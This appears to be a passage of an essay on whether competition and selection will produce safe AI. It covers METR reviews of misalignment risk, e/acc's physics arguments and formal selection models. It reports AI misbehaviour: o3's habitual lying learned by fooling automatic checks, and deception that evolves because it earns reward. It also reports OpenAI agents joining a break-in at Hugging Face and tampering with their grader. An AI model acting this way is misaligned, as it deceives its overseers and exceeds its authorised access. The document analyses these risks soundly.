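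Insurance could reward safety more directly. But in late 2025 several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain policies, and from January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for the industry, offered a similar exclusion for generative AI. Such exclusions make businesses more cautious about using AI at all, but they don't favour safer models over less safe ones. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has a more promising approach. It tests AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance for those that pass. This rewards developers for fixing faults that testers can find, such as leaking data or inventing answers.

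The Pentagon, a very large customer, has punished Anthropic for restricting how its models are used. In February 2026 it demanded that Anthropic stop forbidding their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. It was still banning Anthropic's Mythos model in September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Ordinary users reacted the other way, and Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps soon after the refusal. Both groups were reacting to a policy Anthropic had announced publicly, and neither could have reacted the same way to a flaw in the model that nobody had noticed.

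### Faults that buyers cannot see

Some faults are hard even for specialists to find. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

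If the review is right, years of fierce competition between AI companies haven't caused a catastrophe mainly because the systems weren't able to do much more harm than they did. That would weaken the accelerationist argument that this record shows competition produces reasonably safe systems. Limited ability offers less protection with every more capable model, and competition makes such models arrive sooner.

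Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more reassuring. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that a severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. It also considers misalignment that appears only in certain situations, which may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Customers who use a model every day could be very satisfied with it even if it had any of these problems.

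The review was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, though it did neither. METR later got much more access for a study of a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

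METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are a sensible precaution for a company that worries about a race, and they also protect a commercial advantage. But they mean that a hospital choosing between two AI models can read METR's conclusions about one of them without being able to check the reasons.

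## The case that evolution will produce safe AI

Customers can't inspect an AI model for hidden faults, but some accelerationists think they don't need to. For thousands of years, dog breeders produced gentle animals by breeding from the dogs they liked, without knowing what a gene was. These accelerationists argue that if people keep choosing the AI systems that serve them well, AI will become helpful in the same way.

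Nick Land and the founders of e/acc go much further. They think that whatever wins the competition is an improvement, even if it replaces humans. This view gives people no reason to expect safety, because a world in which machines had displaced everyone could still count as a success. A defender of AI who starts with the example of gentle dogs and ends with this view is no longer arguing that AI will be safe.

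### Breeding AI like dogs

In *The canine model of AGI* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Tyler Cowen argues that dogs became friendly because people preferred friendly dogs and controlled which ones reproduced. Dogs that cooperated got food and help with their puppies. The result is imperfect, since dogs take a lot of time and money and scratch sofas, but many owners think they are worth it. Verdon also used the dog analogy on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

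In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the AI researcher known as Davidad argues that economic selection now favours alignment because misaligned products don't sell. He also thinks that training models on written principles makes them "gooder and gooder". But the same competitive market produced OpenAI's o3, whose habitual lying he blames on another kind of training, in which models learned to fool automatic checks of their answers.

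Breeders get what they select for, which may differ from what they want. People who liked flat faces bred bulldogs that struggle to breathe, much as users who liked agreeable answers helped to produce a ChatGPT that flattered them. Dogs are also easier to judge than AI systems. A dog may wait until its owner is out to steal food, but it can't work out which behaviour will get it bred and fake it for years.

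### The will of the universe

E/acc's theory rests on physicist Jeremy England's work. Living things take in concentrated energy, such as sunlight or food, use it to grow and reproduce, and give it off as heat. Physicists call this loss of useful energy dissipation and measure it by the increase in entropy. England proposes that when an outside source keeps supplying energy to matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that dissipate more of it, other things being equal. He calls this "dissipative adaptation".

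Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that life spreads because the universe favours it, and that e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. They call the end point the "technocapital singularity".

England's mathematics starts from a result that G. E. Crooks published in 1999. If a process produces entropy S, it is e^S times as likely as its exact reverse, or about 22,000 times as likely when S is 10. This is why rolling billiard balls come to a stop, but balls at rest never start moving by drawing heat from the cloth.

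England uses this to compare two states a system might end up in. Which one is more likely depends on how much energy the system dissipates, how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could go back, and how consistent the dissipation is across the possible routes. A state that dissipates a lot of energy can therefore still be the less likely one.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation but finds that it reveals very little about life in general. Sunlight turns into heat whether it lands on a tree or on bare soil, so the tree hardly changes the total heat produced. Mercury receives roughly as much solar energy as Earth and has no life. The theory also needs an outside energy source, and nobody knows of one for the universe as a whole.

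If the goal were to produce entropy, life would be a poor way to do it. Supermassive black holes account for about 25 orders of magnitude more entropy than all the stars, and throwing nutrients into a black hole produces far more entropy than feeding them to bacteria. A comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes England's own 2015 warning that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

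Even if e/acc were right about the physics, that would only establish what tends to happen, and e/acc would still need a reason to think it good. For most of history, natural causes killed a large share of children before they grew up, and nobody takes that as an argument against vaccines. One reader answered the founding text with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. And if the tendency were as strong as gravity, it would continue without a movement on Twitter to promote it.

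A defender could reply that selection also produced human values, so the values that survive will be those that favour growth. This is a prediction about what people will believe, and it doesn't show that those beliefs will be right. A dictatorship might also make its values last by shooting its critics.

Jezos and bayeslord do care about consciousness. They say we need not worry about "zombie" intelligence, which would be clever but feel nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete it. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* is right to call this claim a crux, because a future of unfeeling machines would be a failure even by e/acc's own standards. Jezos and bayeslord offer no evidence for the claim, and bacteria have thrived for billions of years, apparently without consciousness.

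Accelerationists also argue that humans would not exist if every earlier species had feared its successors. This is true, but humans benefited because they were the successors. If AI replaced humans, they would be in the position of the species that died out.

Finally, accelerationists use Fisher's theorem from biology to defend variety and free markets. According to the theorem, selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of all AI systems leave one copy each and the other half leave three, so the average is two. In the next generation, three-quarters of the systems are the faster-copying kind, and the average is 2.5. But fitness here means only the rate of copying, so a harmful program such as a computer virus can be very fit. The theorem also assumes that offspring resemble their parents. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing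 AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that average fitness can fall when AI systems design their own successors.

### Selection without a breeder

Dan Hendrycks agrees with e/acc that evolution applies to AI but draws the opposite conclusion. His *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. AI meets all three because companies build many different models, reuse code, data and methods from earlier ones, and drop the models that do badly.

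Selection then favours whatever spreads, which need not be good for anyone. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, which spread rapidly and drove its followers to terrible acts that also harmed themselves. He expects companies and armies that let AI make decisions to beat those that wait for human approval. He also expects the AIs that gain influence and avoid replacement to last longest.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They argue that Hendrycks has not shown that AI will acquire the drives for survival and dominance typical of evolved animals. Those drives come from blind competition in the wild, but AI development looks more like domestication, in which people select with a purpose in mind.

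Boudry argues in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* that AI systems are more domesticated than house cats. Most cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. GPT-5 came from selection by designers, customers and regulators, not from unguided competition between models. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI must turn selfish, but it is awkward for accelerationists to use because they want to weaken regulators, one of the groups doing the selecting.

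Both sides agree that losing control of the selection would be dangerous. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats Boudry's view that AI evolving without human supervision could gravely endanger society. The article responds to a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry on "evolvable AI", or systems that can replicate, vary and undergo selection. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the three warn that this process could bring a transition to a new stage of evolution if it escapes tight human control. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

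### When buyers can't quite see what they are buying

Even human buyers can select for the wrong thing. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software decides how much of each to make and copies itself onto every new machine. Ideally, each machine makes one replacement and otherwise produces consumer goods. Then a copying error creates software that makes slightly more than one replacement. Firms still control the electricity, so they can unplug any machine.

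What happens next depends on how well buyers understand the software:

- If they understand it perfectly, the price of the faulty machines can fall to zero. Firms stop giving them enough power to multiply, and the efficient economy is stable.
- If they can't tell machines apart, faulty ones get as much power as the rest and spread. The only stable outcome is an economy that makes nothing but machines and leaves people with no goods at all.
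- If they have an accurate but imperfect measure of how many copies a machine makes, the only stable outcome is still the one with no goods for people.

Some arithmetic shows where the surprising last result comes from. Suppose measurements can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies, with large errors rarer than small ones (a triangular distribution), and people destroy the offspring of any machine whose reading is too high for a normal machine. They detect software that makes 1.1 copies half the time, so it leaves 0.55 surviving copies on average and dies out. They detect software that makes 1.01 copies only 0.5% of the time, so it leaves about 1.005 surviving copies (1.01 × 0.995) and spreads, which is why the market removes obvious faults but not subtle ones.

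But a stable outcome can take a very long time to reach. In this example the faulty software takes about 140 generations to double. If the measurements were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading fault would take about 14,000 generations. The theorem also requires the largest errors to be very rare. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally common, the software that makes 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time and die out. So the model is a good reason both to doubt that the market will correct small faults unaided and to invest in better monitoring.

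It also assumes that software passes on its faults unchanged. But real developers can retrain a model or start again, which dog breeders can't do. In Pinter's model, prices restrain agents whose aims are fixed. For Ely and Szentes, selection changes the aims themselves, and prices prevent this only if buyers can see those aims.

### Can AI agents keep each other aligned?

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) considers a future in which humans no longer have any control over AI agents. The agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and two farms must trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give humans to drink and how much to use to gain more farms. An agent that gives beer away grows more slowly, so selection works against generosity.

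Each agent follows a constitution, a short list of written principles, and can read its trading partner's before agreeing to trade. Chassang ran simulations in which an OpenAI language model made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. In each round, 40 farms died and the successful ones replaced them with farms that inherited their constitutions. The agents also revised their own principles as they went along. He tried four starting constitutions:

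- Altruists give humans at least half of their beer and trade with anyone.
- Enforcers do the same but refuse partners who don't promise humans at least 40%.
- Norm enforcers also refuse partners who aren't as selective about trade as they are.
- Pragmatic enforcers apply these restrictions only while average giving stays above 40%, and give less when a partner doesn't share.

Average results from ten runs of each were as follows:

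| Starting constitution | Beer produced | Beer for humans | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Norm enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Open competition among generous agents produced the most beer but left humans with the least. Boycotts helped but wasted output, and giving still declined under every constitution. Under the first three, humans received only about 6% by the last twenty rounds. The agents diluted their promises to humans or replaced them with useful notes about seeds, but rarely became openly selfish.

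Chassang's mathematics explains part of the decline. When everyone is an enforcer, an agent loses nothing if it stops checking its partners. Once enough agents have stopped, selfish ones can find partners. Norm enforcers prevent this by excluding anyone who relaxes the rules, so they can defeat a few selfish newcomers in a large population.

Repeated mutations in a small population can still overwhelm norm enforcers. Because enforcers give away half their beer, they grow faster than selfish agents only while they make up more than two-thirds of the population. With ten agents and very rare mutations, Chassang's formula implies that enforcers would prevail about 0.2% of the time.

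Pragmatic enforcers do much better in theory because they stop sharing when they are losing. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, they make up the whole population at least half the time. Humans would have to accept getting nothing while the enforcers are losing. Chassang admits that equal mutation rates are optimistic, since there are many more ways to weaken a promise than to rediscover it. Agents must also be able to trust the constitutions they read, and every producer must be small enough to need partners. If these conditions hold, a population of agents might protect human interests for some time, but only because someone wrote rules for punishing agents that don't.

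### Who does the selecting

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider a world in which people have partial control over AI systems and the systems still need people for some things. They ask when that need would favour helpful AI. Their answer depends on failures that hit every copy of a system at once, after which people decide which copies to restore.

In an example with invented numbers, a self-serving copy of an AI system normally leaves two successors per generation, while a helpful copy leaves 1.5 because it spends resources on people. After nine normal generations, a fault shuts down every copy, and people restore only the helpful ones. A purely self-serving family dies out, a purely helpful one grows 38-fold, and one in which half of each generation is helpful grows 77-fold. Selection therefore favours some helpfulness, though less than people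 would like. If people restored every copy, or if the systems could restore themselves, the self-serving family would grow the most, 512-fold.

Lo and Zhao expect both conditions to weaken. AI systems may learn to recover without help. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, and everyone benefits when somebody else does it. Harsher penalties may not solve the problem, because if evaluators make mistakes, they can end up rewarding systems that hide their misbehaviour. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, there may be too little of it for humans to survive.

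In July, OpenAI's agents gave a small example of selection without a breeder. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test helped break into Hugging Face. The agents shared methods on a message board, and newcomers picked up the goals of those already there. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task but that it should continue because its peers were doing it. Another called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused. Chassang stresses that the agents don't seem to have made full copies of themselves. Instead, ideas spread from one agent to another, which needs no new training and takes much less time.

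People still decide which models get computing power. In Harris's theory, humans likewise control how many resources each AI system's successors receive, while the AI systems decide what those successors are like. This resembles dog breeding, except that dogs don't design their puppies to appeal to the breeder.

Suppose evaluators reward both real and faked usefulness. A system that scores 6 for real usefulness and fakes another 3 then beats an honest one that scores 7. Harris shows that if deception adds to fitness in this way, evolution will favour both capability and deception. He suggests allocating resources by objective tests and limiting how much a system can gain by succeeding. This would help more with tasks a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs, than with honesty or good judgement, which are harder to test. Many of OpenAI's agents spent their effort trying to fool or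 tamper with the program that graded them.

Competition also gives companies a reason to let AI systems choose their successors. If an AI system can pick the best of a thousand candidates overnight and a human committee needs a month, a company that keeps its committee falls behind. A rule that people must examine and approve each new generation would keep humans in charge of selection, the condition that made dogs friendly. It would also deliberately slow AI development, so accelerationists who rely on the dog analogy have a reason to support such a slowdown.
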